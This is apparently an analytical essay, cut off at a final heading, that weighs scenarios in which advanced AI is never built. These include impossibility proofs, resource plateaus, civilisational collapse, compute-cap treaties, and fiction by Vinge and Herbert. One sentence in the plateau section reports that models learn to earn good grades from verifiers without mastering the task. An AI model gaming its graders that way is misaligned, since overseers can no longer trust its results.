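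The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. In an ergodic process, the average over one long history equals the average over many possible histories. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal probability. Average wealth across all players grows by 5% a round ((1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05). But this average is misleading for nearly every player, because a typical player loses about 5% a round (√(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95).

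Machine learning has a related weakness. Its mathematical guarantees depend on future situations coming from the same distribution as the training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never meets this condition, so excellent results on past data don't guarantee good results in new situations.

But the lack of a guarantee doesn't show that machines must fail. Human brains also learn from a limited past and have no guarantee about the future, yet Landgrebe and Smith accept that brains are entirely physical and respond well to new situations. Evolution produced brains without any mathematical model. Landgrebe and Smith reply to one version of this objection that nobody could measure the roughly 10²⁶ particles needed to simulate a brain exactly. This is surely right, but advanced AI only has to do the brain's intellectual work, which may not require an exact copy.

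Landgrebe and Smith also predict that models will fail on new tests that require sequences absent from their training data. But a model helped to find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was absent from all training data. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that mathematics is unusually orderly compared with conversation or practical judgment. That would protect part of their claim, but it would concede that models can do a large share of intellectual work. They also acknowledge that flaws in AI benchmarks don't prove AGI impossible.

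### The claim that learning it would take too long

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that a program with human-like intelligence might exist but be impossible to find in any reasonable time. They accept that human thinking is a form of computation, and they imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect perfect examples of what people do in different situations and use any learning method, including ones not yet invented.

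Her target is very low. She needs a program A, no longer than some limit, that picks a human-like behavior slightly more often than chance:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

Here s is a situation, B_s is the set of things a person might do in it, B is the set of all possible behaviors, and n is the length of the description s needs. The margin ε(n) can be small, but it can't shrink faster than every power of 1/n. Even this success needs to occur only with non-negligible probability.

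The proof links Dr. Ingenia's task to a known hard problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver is given a source of data and told that either some short, efficient program predicts the data perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The solver has to say which is true. An earlier theorem showed that this problem is intractable, meaning that the work grows astronomically as the problem gets larger. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could run it on the data and test the resulting program on fresh examples. If the program beat chance, the first case would be true, and otherwise the second. Her method would therefore solve an intractable problem quickly, so it can't exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that looks human-like until someone tests it rigorously.

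*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a serious gap in the proof. The proof works only if Dr. Ingenia's method can learn from any data source that a computer can sample efficiently. Some of those sources are hopeless to learn from, such as the output of a cryptographic scrambling function. But her method only has to learn human behavior, which has a great deal of structure, and nobody has shown that human behavior is one of the hopeless cases.

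The same reasoning would also imply that computers can't learn to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, though they learned to do so years ago. It would even rule out learning to sort dark images from light ones. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human-like AI is learnable, and notes that a suitable learning method may never be found. Still, the objection seems to defeat the theorem as a proof about AGI.

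Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an argument from evolution. If a physical process can't feasibly produce creatures with human-level language, then either their appearance on Earth was an exponentially unlikely accident or, contrary to what most computer scientists believe, P = NP, which would make many apparently intractable problems tractable. Guerzhoy finds P = NP easier to believe than the accident. The argument is weaker than it looks, because we could only find ourselves on a planet where the accident had happened. Evolution also had a whole planet and billions of years, so its success doesn't show that a company has the resources to do the same.

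Even if the theorem were repaired, it would apply only to systems that imitate what people do. A system can instead learn mathematics by attempting proofs and checking them, whether or not its attempts resemble a person's. Van Rooij and colleagues also accept that human-like AI is possible in principle. If they were right, building it could easily take longer than civilization lasts, which in practice would mean never.

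### Takahashi's upper bound

*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2018) describes four long-run outcomes. In three, machines become capable enough to act on their own, and these outcomes differ in whether one system dominates the rest. In the fourth, the "upper-bound scenario", human-designed machines and their descendants stay below human level and never learn to operate without human instructions.

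Takahashi lists six constraints that could decide between these outcomes:

- autonomy, or the ability to handle many tasks and unexpected situations;
- the ability of a system to improve its own design;
- the minimum energy that computing requires;
- the time needed to develop and test new hardware;
- the difficulty of outpredicting rivals;
- the speed of light, which delays communication within a large system.

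Only the first two lead to the upper-bound scenario, and both have to hold, because engineers who can't design a human-level machine directly might still design a weaker one that improves itself past that level. The other four mainly limit how far a superintelligence could pull ahead of its competitors, so they can't prevent advanced AI.

Takahashi thinks physics doesn't forbid human-level machines, because the minimum energy needed for computing is far below what the brain uses. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules, from which Takahashi roughly estimates a minimum of about 10⁻¹⁸ joules for a simple arithmetic operation. The brain performs perhaps 10¹⁶ operations a second on about 10 watts, or 10⁻¹⁵ joules each, so physics would allow a machine to do the same computing with about a thousandth of the energy. Takahashi leaves open only whether anyone can develop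 such machines at a realistic cost.

High cost is a poor reason to expect that advanced AI will never be developed, because costs can fall. Takahashi also makes an assumption close to Bostrom's completion conjecture, which makes the upper-bound scenario very unlikely. Current evidence increasingly counts against both of the scenario's constraints. Models now carry out long software tasks without step-by-step direction, although people still choose the goals. According to an article from the University of Sydney, today's AI cannot make itself smarter. That may be true of a model acting alone, but AI already appears to be speeding up the human researchers who build its successors, if METR's estimate for Anthropic is roughly right.

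### Running out of money, chips, energy or data

A shortage of resources could stop AI before it reached any fundamental limit. Özcan and colleagues describe this in detail in their plateau scenario. Companies use up the high-quality text on the internet, and artificial data proves expensive and ineffective. They turn to training by trial and error, with programs called verifiers that grade each attempt. This works well for mathematics and code, but every new field needs its own verifier, and models learn to get good grades without mastering the task. Meanwhile, a trade war and an economic downturn drive investors away.

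In one scenario, the leading company bets in 2027 on one last training run with five times the computing power of any public model. In the ending A Bright Winter, the gains are modest, AI stocks crash, and startups turn to practical products. In Decentralised Mayhem, the run succeeds, and a rival matches it four months later. The plateau therefore depends on the result of a single training run. Even in A Bright Winter, investors start to return in 2028.

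As this scenario expected, models have improved fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer. But the predicted halt hasn't happened, and investors haven't left.

Companies could give up on advanced AI because their spending on it can't keep growing rapidly forever. Suppose a training run costs $1 billion and each new generation needs five times as much computing. If chips got no cheaper, the fifth generation after it would cost about $3.1 trillion. Companies would probably stop before then. Morrison (2025) points out that many technologies have proved too expensive or too dangerous to continue producing. But a project that is too expensive in one decade may be affordable in a later one.

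Chips won't become more efficient forever either. By Takahashi's figures, a modern chip uses roughly 3,500 times the theoretical minimum energy each time it switches. That leaves room for about twelve more doublings in efficiency before conventional designs reach the limit, or 36 years if each doubling takes three. Other designs, such as reversible computers that avoid erasing information, might get past that limit.

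A shortage of resources such as power or training data could permanently prevent advanced AI only if the technology needs far more than the world can supply. The human brain is good evidence that it doesn't. A scientist's brain uses less power than an incandescent light bulb, and a scientist reads a tiny fraction of the text that a language model is trained on. Nobody yet knows how to match that efficiency, but research can fix a lack of knowledge, so a shortage would probably only delay advanced AI.

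Diminishing returns lead to the same conclusion. Vinge half-jokingly proposed a law for a world he called "Legacy Software Forever", in which the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of hardware performance. Each doubling of computing power would then add the same small improvement. Progress would be very slow, but because a logarithm has no upper limit, software would eventually reach any given level unless hardware stopped improving first.

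The more serious current obstacle may be that AI agents don't learn on the job. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that when people use AI, the human effort required grows in proportion to the size of the task, as long as agents don't learn while they work, people supply the goals, and some results need human judgment. If agents did learn during a task, the effort of instructing them might grow only logarithmically, so each tenfold increase in task size would add the same amount of instruction. *The Novelty Bottleneck* considers this the most likely way for its thesis to fail, but expects it to require an architectural breakthrough. That could take many years, though the argument doesn't rule it out.

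### A ceiling just below the best minds

In a scenario posted online in June 2025, in response to a call for alternatives to *AI 2027*, the limit is much higher. AI becomes reliable and can work for long periods, but its general intelligence stalls. In 2027, about 4% of people are still smarter than the best models, and humans still do most AI research. Robots and AI agents take over nearly all other work, but humanity never reaches other stars. By 2035, most Americans live fairly comfortably and spend their days on an AI-generated social network.

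This scenario is closer to the present than the plateau is. It allows for models that beat every human wherever answers are easy to check, so the Riemann proof doesn't refute it. Models still fall short in difficult, novel research, roughly where METR found them weak. This world barely avoids advanced AI, since machines do most intellectual work but can't take over science.

The explanation for the ceiling is that high intelligence needs an enormous amount of computing, and that human geniuses may be close to the maximum intelligence for a system the size of a brain. Even if that is true, a machine could be larger than a brain. The scenario's economy also grows by 20% a year, which would pay for many more chips.

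One argument for a technical ceiling is the apparent absence of aliens. If civilizations usually built superintelligence, some would have spread across the galaxy and we would have seen them, so perhaps most settle into comfortable stagnation instead. But life or intelligence may be rare, and a civilization with capable robots might spread without superintelligence. The absence of aliens is therefore weak evidence for a technical ceiling.

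The four tests from earlier give the following results for the technical routes.

| Route | Mechanism | Fit with present facts | Consistency | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age of Failed Dreams | Clear | Fails at the first link | Good at first, but strained in The Golden Age | Weak, since one good method restarts progress |
| Mathematical impossibility | Disputed | Poor for mathematics, unsettled for judgment | Has to explain how brains succeed | Permanent if true |
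| Intractable learning | The proof covers arbitrary data, not human behavior | Poor | Has to explain how evolution succeeded | Almost permanent if true |
| Upper bound | Development costs too much | Getting worse | In tension with its own assumptions | Weak if costs fall |
| Plateau | Clear | Right about verifiers, wrong so far about a halt | Good over a few years | Weak |
| Ceiling below the best minds | Speculative | Fairly good | A booming economy could buy more computing | Needs a limit that nobody has demonstrated |

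The two routes that would last are the ones with the most doubtful arguments, while the better-supported obstacles would probably only cause delay.

### Collapse and recovery

A collapse of civilisation can stop AI development even if the technology works. Vinge called one version "The Machines Stop". He doubted that bad software could bring down everything, as long as people used many different programs. He worried more about semiconductors, because nearly every machine contains them and certain parts are alike. An electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can destroy electronics, might disable a huge number of machines at once. He suggested encouraging hobbyists who build things without semiconductors, since their skills might save civilisation.

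The chip industry would be the easiest part of AI development to lose. Few factories make advanced chips, so a major war could end production without killing most people. Expertise would take longer to lose, perhaps a generation in which nobody could practice it. But survivors would still have textbooks, research papers and old machines, and unlike the first inventors, they would know that AI had worked before.

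Survivors might also have the AI itself. Developers can already compress capable models to run offline on a laptop, and copies of downloadable models exist all over the world. Storage devices decay, so someone would have to keep recopying the files. If they did, Vinge's dumpster divers might find a system that could explain how to build its successor.

A collapse would permanently prevent advanced AI only if the survivors lost the ability to rebuild an industrial society. This is conceivable, because people have already burned much of the coal and oil that was easiest to reach, and a damaged climate could make farming unreliable. But ruined cities would be full of refined metal, and a slower recovery could use wood, water and wind. Vinge asked whether full recovery from a major catastrophe was possible, and admitted that "we know almost nothing about such cycles".

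If civilization can recover, Bostrom's point about cycles applies, and repeated collapse only gives people more attempts at building advanced AI. Suppose civilization falls and recovers every 2,000 years, and each cycle has a 10% chance of producing advanced AI before the next fall. The chance that nobody had built it after 50,000 years would be only about 7%. That chance would be higher if each cycle used up more of the accessible fuel and so made the next recovery harder.

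Collapse does well on the first two tests. Its mechanism is clear, and the nuclear weapons and fragile supply chains it needs already exist, though the disaster might have to come soon. The consistency test is harder to pass, because the damage has to end industry everywhere but leave people alive. A collapse that passed the durability test as well would probably leave small farming communities that never rebuilt a chip factory and eventually died out.

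## Scenarios in which people decide not to build it

People could also refuse to build advanced AI. This route has the most detailed plans, because several groups want governments to follow it. But these groups mostly want to wait until AI is safe, so their plans describe a long delay. A scenario in which advanced AI is never developed would also have to explain what keeps the refusal going.

### Closing the gates

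Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI. In *Close the Gates* (2023), he argued that humanity should choose not to develop superhuman general-purpose AI. He expanded the argument into an essay, *Keep the Future Human*, in 2025.

In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre treats AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Systems with only one or two of these properties are much easier to manage. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent but does one job when asked. A self-driving car acts on its own but can only drive. A chatbot can be intelligent and general but does nothing until somebody types a question. Aguirre wants developers to avoid building systems that combine all three properties.

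Aguirre sets out his plan in Keep The Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, which treats superintelligence and AGI differently. To prevent superintelligence, governments would cap the computation that goes into any model at 10²⁷ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that AI chips perform. They would also limit how fast a model runs to 10²⁰ FLOP a second. When Aguirre proposed the first cap, no company had trained a model with that much computation. But training runs were growing four- to fivefold a year, so some may have passed it since.

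Much of the enforcement would happen inside the chips. An AI chip can sign messages with a secret cryptographic key, and an inspector can locate the chip by timing its replies. Light travels 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometers of the inspector's station. Regulators could also license a fixed amount of computing, after which the chip stops until they renew the license. If renewal required signatures from several governments, no single government could unlock the chips.

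A cap loose enough to allow useful AI probably wouldn't prevent AGI, so Aguirre relies mainly on legal liability to do that. Anyone who built or ran a system with high levels of all three properties would have to pay for the harm it caused, even if they had been careful. Every company involved would share the liability, and executives could in some cases face criminal charges. Developers could avoid these rules by showing that their system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. Aguirre hopes that companies would then decide AGI wasn't worth the risk. If companies went ahead anyway, courts could order a halt. A licensing system would follow.

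Liability is a reasonable deterrent for a company that expects to still exist when it is sued. It would do little to deter a government, or a company whose leaders think no court could hold them liable once they have AGI.

Aguirre doesn't want to shrink the AI industry much. In Keep The Future Human, he expects tool AI to remain an enormous business that needs huge amounts of hardware. He also hopes programmers will learn to prove mathematically that a system has certain properties, such as that a person can always shut it down.

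The plan is out of date in one important respect. Most leading models were fairly passive in early 2025, but by December 2026 AI agents could do about a working week of software work on their own. These agents already combine a good deal of autonomy with generality and intelligence, so in a scenario that starts now, either companies would have to withdraw products they already sell or regulators would have to accept that the agents are controllable enough to exempt.

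Even if the plan in Keep The Future Human succeeded completely, the world could still have advanced AI. Its stated goal is to keep AI's general capability at "approximately human level". A passive system that could do virtually all intellectual work on request might qualify for an exemption, but it would still be advanced AI. Aguirre also leaves open the possibility of building controllable AGI later, after a global discussion.

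### A treaty against superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California research group, expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. Its staff have written the most complete plan for preventing superintelligence from being built. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles with a commentary on each. It borrows from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, as does the shorter *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023).

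Scher and colleagues are mainly worried about superintelligence, but the treaty they propose is meant to stop development before anyone builds AGI that could automate AI research. If it worked, it would also prevent advanced AI. The United States and China would lead it, and each could veto any major decision. Its main limits would apply to training.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
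| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site, and developers may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model from before the treaty | Banned |

The upper limit is one-thousandth of Aguirre's. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models that exceeded it. People could keep using those models but couldn't substantially improve them.

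To enforce the limits, governments would have to find the chips. Within 120 days, each country would move every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which are widely used AI chips, into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. Inspectors would watch the facilities with cameras, measure their power use and rerun samples of the declared work. They could also require slow cables between chips, since training a model needs much faster connections than running one. Other inspectors would track new chips from the factory onward.

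The treaty would also ban research that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in some organizations. Whistleblowers could claim asylum abroad.

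If a country broke the rules, the others would normally begin with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centers. A country could leave the agreement after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters, and the others could still attack it if it then tried to build superintelligence.

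Scher and colleagues want the restrictions to last until researchers have spent years successfully solving alignment problems, experts agree that the methods would work on superintelligence, and governments can control misuse. They suggest this might take decades. Their plan ends with building superintelligence safely, so if everything goes well, the treaty only delays it.

Scher and colleagues thought MIRI's draft treaty would have been technically sufficient in 2025, but they warned that waiting would make it harder to enforce. Once AI can do much of AI research, inspectors have to monitor how people use existing models as well as what new ones they train. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that the models of the time didn't obviously pose this problem. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed by October 2026, largely because of AI, suggests that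 current models do. A scenario that begins today would therefore need a more intrusive treaty than MIRI's draft.

### Making refusal attractive

In a scenario for its Existential Hope program, the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes beneficial technology, began instead with what people might gain from AI with limited agency. The scenario's premise, according to the institute, is that advanced tools could provide many of the benefits people expect from AGI. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote it after interviews and rounds of feedback. They list 13 contributors, including Aguirre and researchers from Anthropic, Google and DeepMind.

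If tools can already cure diseases and raise incomes, voters and investors have less reason to want AGI, which a ban alone doesn't achieve. Inspectors then have fewer violators to catch. A ban would also be easier to defend if people didn't seem to be giving up much.

But better tools also make AGI easier to build. A tool that designs chips or writes software can help a forbidden project, and enough tools working together could amount to advanced AI. Competition is also a problem, because a company that has a person check every decision may lose to one that doesn't. Keep The Future Human gives the example of a chief executive whose AI advice is good so often that their role shrinks to clicking "yes, go ahead", which leaves the company with an autonomous system that nobody there decided to build.

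The scenario also covers too short a period to show that AGI never arrives. Foresight Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* sets it in 2035 and says that it is not a prediction. A commenter on the launch announcement, apparently a member of the project team, wrote that the experts saw tool AI as a great solution, but "mostly interim", and thought they might have reacted very differently to the idea of locking it in forever.

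Sharpe argues in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* that people should leave AGI alone until they are confident that building it is a good idea. Sharpe's reasons are that AGI might kill everyone, even though it might also bring enormous benefits, and that narrower AI could provide many of the same benefits. Sharpe wants "Let's not build AGI right now, or maybe ever" to become an option that people can discuss, but the essay mainly argues for waiting. It proposes that governments agree now on the warning signs that would trigger a halt, but it doesn't call for an immediate one.

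Sharpe cites past arms treaties as evidence that countries can cooperate, but admits that AI would be harder to inspect and more tempting to build. Sharpe responds to the objection that someone will cheat by saying that arms control has partly succeeded. That is a good answer if the aim is to reduce risk or buy time, but if even one country cheats successfully, advanced AI will have been developed.

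### How long a computing limit lasts

The most measurable weakness of these plans is that better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed to train AI. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed to reach a given level of capability in language models falls by about two-thirds each year.

As an illustration, suppose that advanced AI would take 10²⁸ operations to train with today's methods. That is 10,000 times MIRI's limit of 10²⁴. If the requirement falls threefold a year, it reaches the limit after

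ln(10,000) / ln(3) ≈ 8.4 years.

The last column below shows how long the training would take on 1,000 hidden H100s, each doing about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second.

| Years from now | Computing needed, as a multiple of the limit | Time on 1,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 320 years |
| 2 | 1,100 | 35 years |
| 4 | 120 | 4 years |
| 6 | 14 | 5 months |
| 8.4 | 1 | 12 days |
| 10 | 0.17 | 2 days |

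At first, a secret project of this size is hopeless. After six years it is a serious threat, although the training is still illegal. After 8.4 years, a developer could train advanced AI without exceeding the limit.

The rate at which better algorithms reduce the computing needed is uncertain. *Keep The Future Human* cites a reduction of 2.5 times a year for image recognition, and at that rate the limit would last about ten years. If AI has since doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, so that the requirement falls ninefold a year, the limit would last only 4.2 years. Progress can also come in jumps: Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. But these rates come from a period when researchers could run large experiments freely, so progress under a strict treaty would probably be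 slower.

Governments could respond by lowering the limit. To keep pace with a threefold annual improvement, they would have to cut a limit of 10²⁴ to about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ within ten years. A single H100 could do that much computing in about five hours. Inspectors would soon have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider morally undesirable.

This is why their treaty restricts research as well as hardware. If a research ban reduced the improvement to 10% a year, the limit in the example would last 97 years. It would last a thousand years only if the improvement stayed below 1% a year. It would last forever only if all future improvements together came to less than 10,000-fold, or if governments kept lowering the limit. Algorithms may have such a natural limit, but a great deal of improvement is probably still possible, because the brain learns from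 far less data than current models do.

### Catching cheats

Scher and colleagues think data centers with 100,000 H100s are hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and they expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. In the example above, the clusters that are hard to find become dangerous within about six years, so inspectors would have to keep getting better at finding them unless research really stopped.

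Under the draft treaty, a surprise inspection requires the agreement of every member of the executive council. The council at first consists of the United States and China, so either country could veto an inspection of its own facilities. The draft partly makes up for this weakness by having both countries run their own intelligence operations and letting them act on what they find, but a country that relies on its spies can't easily prove its case to everyone else.

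A country could also cheat openly by expelling the inspectors. Since the treaty lets countries keep their chips, that country could then start a large training run almost at once. Scher and colleagues considered having countries destroy their chips and close the factories, after which a country that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild them. They rejected this because it would give up the benefits of existing AI. Destroying the chips makes a more convincing scenario for a refusal that has to last centuries, though fewer governments would agree to it.

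### Keeping it going

Even a treaty of unlimited duration can be short-lived. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to ban intermediate-range nuclear missiles indefinitely, and the United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations. If the United States and China each changed leaders every eight years, and each new leader had a 2% chance of abandoning a treaty banning advanced AI, the treaty would have about a 60% chance of lasting a century and less than a 1% chance of lasting a thousand years.

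Those odds would improve if each generation found the technology harder to revive. A research ban might make it harder, because after forty years the people who had trained the largest models would have retired and no one would have replaced them. But their papers would survive, and so would many of their models. Later generations would also have no experience of the danger that led to the treaty, but they would still notice the benefits they were giving up to keep it.

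MIRI's conditions for ending the treaty make a permanent halt even less likely. During the halt, governments would pay researchers to work on making superintelligence safe. If the researchers succeeded, the treaty would no longer be needed. For advanced AI never to be developed, they would have to keep failing, or people would have to decide that they didn't want it even if it was safe. Neither Scher and colleagues nor Aguirre argues against building safe advanced AI, although such an argument would probably give people a more lasting reason to refuse.

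War would severely test an agreement not to build advanced AI. A government that is losing a war may care little about sanctions and be willing to gamble on a dangerous weapon. It would be unlikely to give 12 months' notice. Inspectors would probably have left, and each side would have to guess what the other was doing with its chips.

Enforcement could start a war. Under the draft treaty, countries promise not to treat a justified strike on a data center as aggression. That promise might hold if the target were a small country with no powerful allies, but the United States and China could hardly bomb each other's data centers without risking nuclear war. The treaty therefore works only while both want it to. Keep The Future Human similarly argues that major powers have rarely been prevented from developing technologies they strongly wanted. Militaries have no armies of cloned soldiers, for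 example, because they chose not to create them.

Both sides might also keep wanting a treaty out of self-interest. Keep The Future Human argues that an AI race can end in only four ways: the racers stop, one of them defeats the rest, they destroy each other's ability to continue, or several reach superintelligence together. A country that came close to winning would give its nuclear-armed rivals a motive to attack first. If leaders on both sides believed this, they would have reason to stay in the treaty, and it would last as long as they kept believing it.

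### Whether enforcement needs oppressive power

An obvious objection is that a permanent ban would require a permanent police state. Officials would have to watch the chips, the people who understand them and the governments that might cheat, forever. They could use that much power for other purposes. The MIRI draft suggests that governments might consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity, which does little to ease this fear.

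Keep The Future Human replies that a computing cap needs much less surveillance than people imagine, because so few companies make AI chips. Regulators could work mainly with these companies and collect only basic measurements, without seeing anybody's data or models. Scher and colleagues admit that officials could abuse the treaty, but they think that racing to superintelligence is a greater threat to freedom. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history.

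Both replies are fairly convincing for the first decade or so. Governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict some nuclear research without becoming dictatorships, and monitoring a few hundred large data centers would be a similar task. But both replies depend on AI needing rare and expensive hardware. If that changes, governments will have to watch personal computers or control research much more tightly. Research controls could spread from about 5,000 researchers at the top companies to the millions of people with basic technical knowledge of AI, according to Scher and colleagues' figures.

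The risk that enforcing a ban on advanced AI leads to oppression depends heavily on how long the ban has to last. A free society could probably enforce a ban for twenty years. To enforce one for a thousand years, it would need either a natural limit on how cheap AI can become or citizens who mostly didn't want to break the rules.

### How willing people are

Leading AI companies have recently become more open to limits. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic has also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. This shows that a company can slow down during a race, but Anthropic still intends to train the model. The AI Futures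 Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits that change over time. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, an article in The Next Web, reports that the two would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. This is closer to a promise of "never" than anything in Amodei's announcement, but it is conditional. The proposed limits would allow advanced AI, since they concern how far AI may exceed human ability, and companies could pass each limit by showing that they had adequate safeguards.

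Public opinion is more favorable to a ban. Garrison Lovely reports that large majorities of Americans oppose superhuman AI, which is consistent with a poll of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. In that poll, 64% said that superhuman AI should never be developed, or should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for such limits, and the figure includes people who want only a delay. Tens of thousands of people also signed a public statement in late 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence, but only until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

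A little evidence about support for a permanent ban comes from a commenter on the Foresight Institute announcement, who had surveyed readers of the Effective Altruism Forum. Many of those readers worry about AI, but only one of 39 respondents chose a ban on AI agents. The commenter noted that the question implied a permanent ban and that a temporary one might have had more support. The sample was tiny and unrepresentative, and a ban on agents isn't a ban on advanced AI. Still, it seems plausible that many more people would vote for a ban with an end date or a safety condition than for one with neither. A permanent refusal would then probably have to begin as a temporary ban that each generation chose to extend.

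## Why people find these worlds hard to imagine

Even people who want a world without advanced AI can struggle to believe in one. In January 2024, a writer signing as H.F. described such a world on the Effective Altruism Forum. Humans would remain the dominant intelligent species for more than 10,000 years, AGI would be banned or never invented, and everyone would live for up to about a century. H.F. asked why people couldn't simply accept that. By January 15, after discussions with readers and others, H.F. had added a note saying that permanently stalling technological progress no longer seemed realistic, and that even a long pause might not be feasible.

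If thoughtful people can't picture a world that never builds advanced AI, that may be evidence that such a world is very unlikely, depending on what they find hard to imagine about it.

### Where the attempts break down

Some people can't think of anything that would stop AI. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, tried to imagine signs that a singularity would not happen. He could think of technical obstacles, mainly that engineers might never master the software, but no political ones. He argued that competition would keep the work going even if every government were in "deadly fear" of superhuman machines. Anyone who shares this view and has watched AI models improve will find very little to base a scenario without advanced AI on.

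Other people can describe a world without advanced AI but expect it to collapse. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Concrete positive visions for a future without AGI* wrote that falling birth rates, biological risks and other problems would probably be fatal to such a world. This is a reason to doubt that the world would stay pleasant, but a poor reason to doubt that advanced AI could remain undeveloped, since extinction would also prevent it.

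Dislike can also make these worlds hard to imagine. A future's appeal has little to do with its likelihood, but people have little reason to work out how a future they dislike might last. Most of the effective altruists H.F. had talked to thought a permanently human world was undesirable, or at least worse than the alternatives. H.F. adds that even Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, wouldn't say that AGI should never be developed.

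Finally, many accounts end up describing worlds where AI arrives late. *Concrete positive visions* lists more than a dozen hopeful projects, including cheap energy, prediction markets and new cities with their own laws. But it claims only that things could go well without AGI "at least for a while", and it ends with the hope that a world that had made such progress could "eventually" build AGI safely. In *On Inevitability*, Borretti complains that the "AI 2040" scenario also ends with humans solving alignment and handing the world over to AI. MIRI's treaty ends similarly. These writers may well be able to imagine a world that never develops advanced AI, but most of them hope for safe AI one day and so have no reason to describe such a world.

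All of these people already took AGI seriously, so their reports don't show how common the difficulty is among everyone else.

### How novelists keep superintelligence out

Science-fiction writers once had no trouble imagining such worlds. According to Reason's *Superhuman Imagination*, an interview with Vinge, the most popular works a few decades earlier were set thousands of years in the future, among people much like us. Isaac Asimov's Foundation trilogy is one example. By the time of the interview, many leading writers were unwilling to look more than 20 years ahead. Vinge wrote in 1993 that authors who tried to extrapolate carefully felt "an opaque wall across the future".

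The difficulty is therefore fairly new. It arose because many writers had come to believe that machines would soon overtake people, which made a human galactic empire look naive, and not because writers had become less imaginative. They may have learned something true about technology or followed a fashion, and their difficulty imagining these worlds isn't enough to tell which.

Vinge said that he and his colleagues had "a bag of tricks" for ruling out superhuman machines or keeping them out of the plot. His best-known trick was to change the laws of physics. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), the galaxy has four concentric "Zones of Thought". According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Vinge, Vernor*, no intelligence can exist at the galaxy's core, only limited AI can exist in the Slow Zone around it, where Earth is, and machines can become superhuman farther out. Vinge told McCauley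 (2009), in *Vernor Vinge Norwescon 33 Interview*, that the zones were "just a fiction to make these stories possible".

A later novel, *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), takes place about 30,000 years earlier and entirely within the Slow Zone. As Walton (2011) explains in *A Finite Future*, its characters have never heard of the zones. They know only that AI and certain other technologies have never worked, and they call these "Failed Dreams". Most are content to trade, get rich and have children with the technology they have. The exceptions are the Spiders, an alien species in the middle of a technological boom like our own, who readily believe in rebellious AIs and anti-gravity. Walton thinks the Spiders are in some ways more like us than the human characters are. The novel isn't evidence about the future, but it plausibly suggests that people living through rapid progress may be especially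 bad at imagining that it ends.

Frank Herbert used a ban to keep thinking machines out of his *Dune* novels. According to Metavert's *Dune & the Butlerian Jihad*, humanity destroyed all its computers and thinking machines in a holy war. A commandment now forbids any machine "in the likeness of a human mind", and specially trained people called Mentats do the work of computers. Herbert began the story long after the war and never depicted it himself, so he didn't have to show how the refusal spread everywhere, which is what a non-development scenario most needs to explain. His history may not count as non-development anyway, because people built conscious robots before they destroyed them.

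Neither device would help someone writing a scenario that starts in December 2026. But Vinge and Herbert only needed settings for novels, so they had no reason to look for a realistic mechanism. Vinge's need for a device also depended on his beliefs about the singularity. Walton, who calls it "completely kooky", could presumably write about a human galaxy without any special physics.

### What psychologists have found

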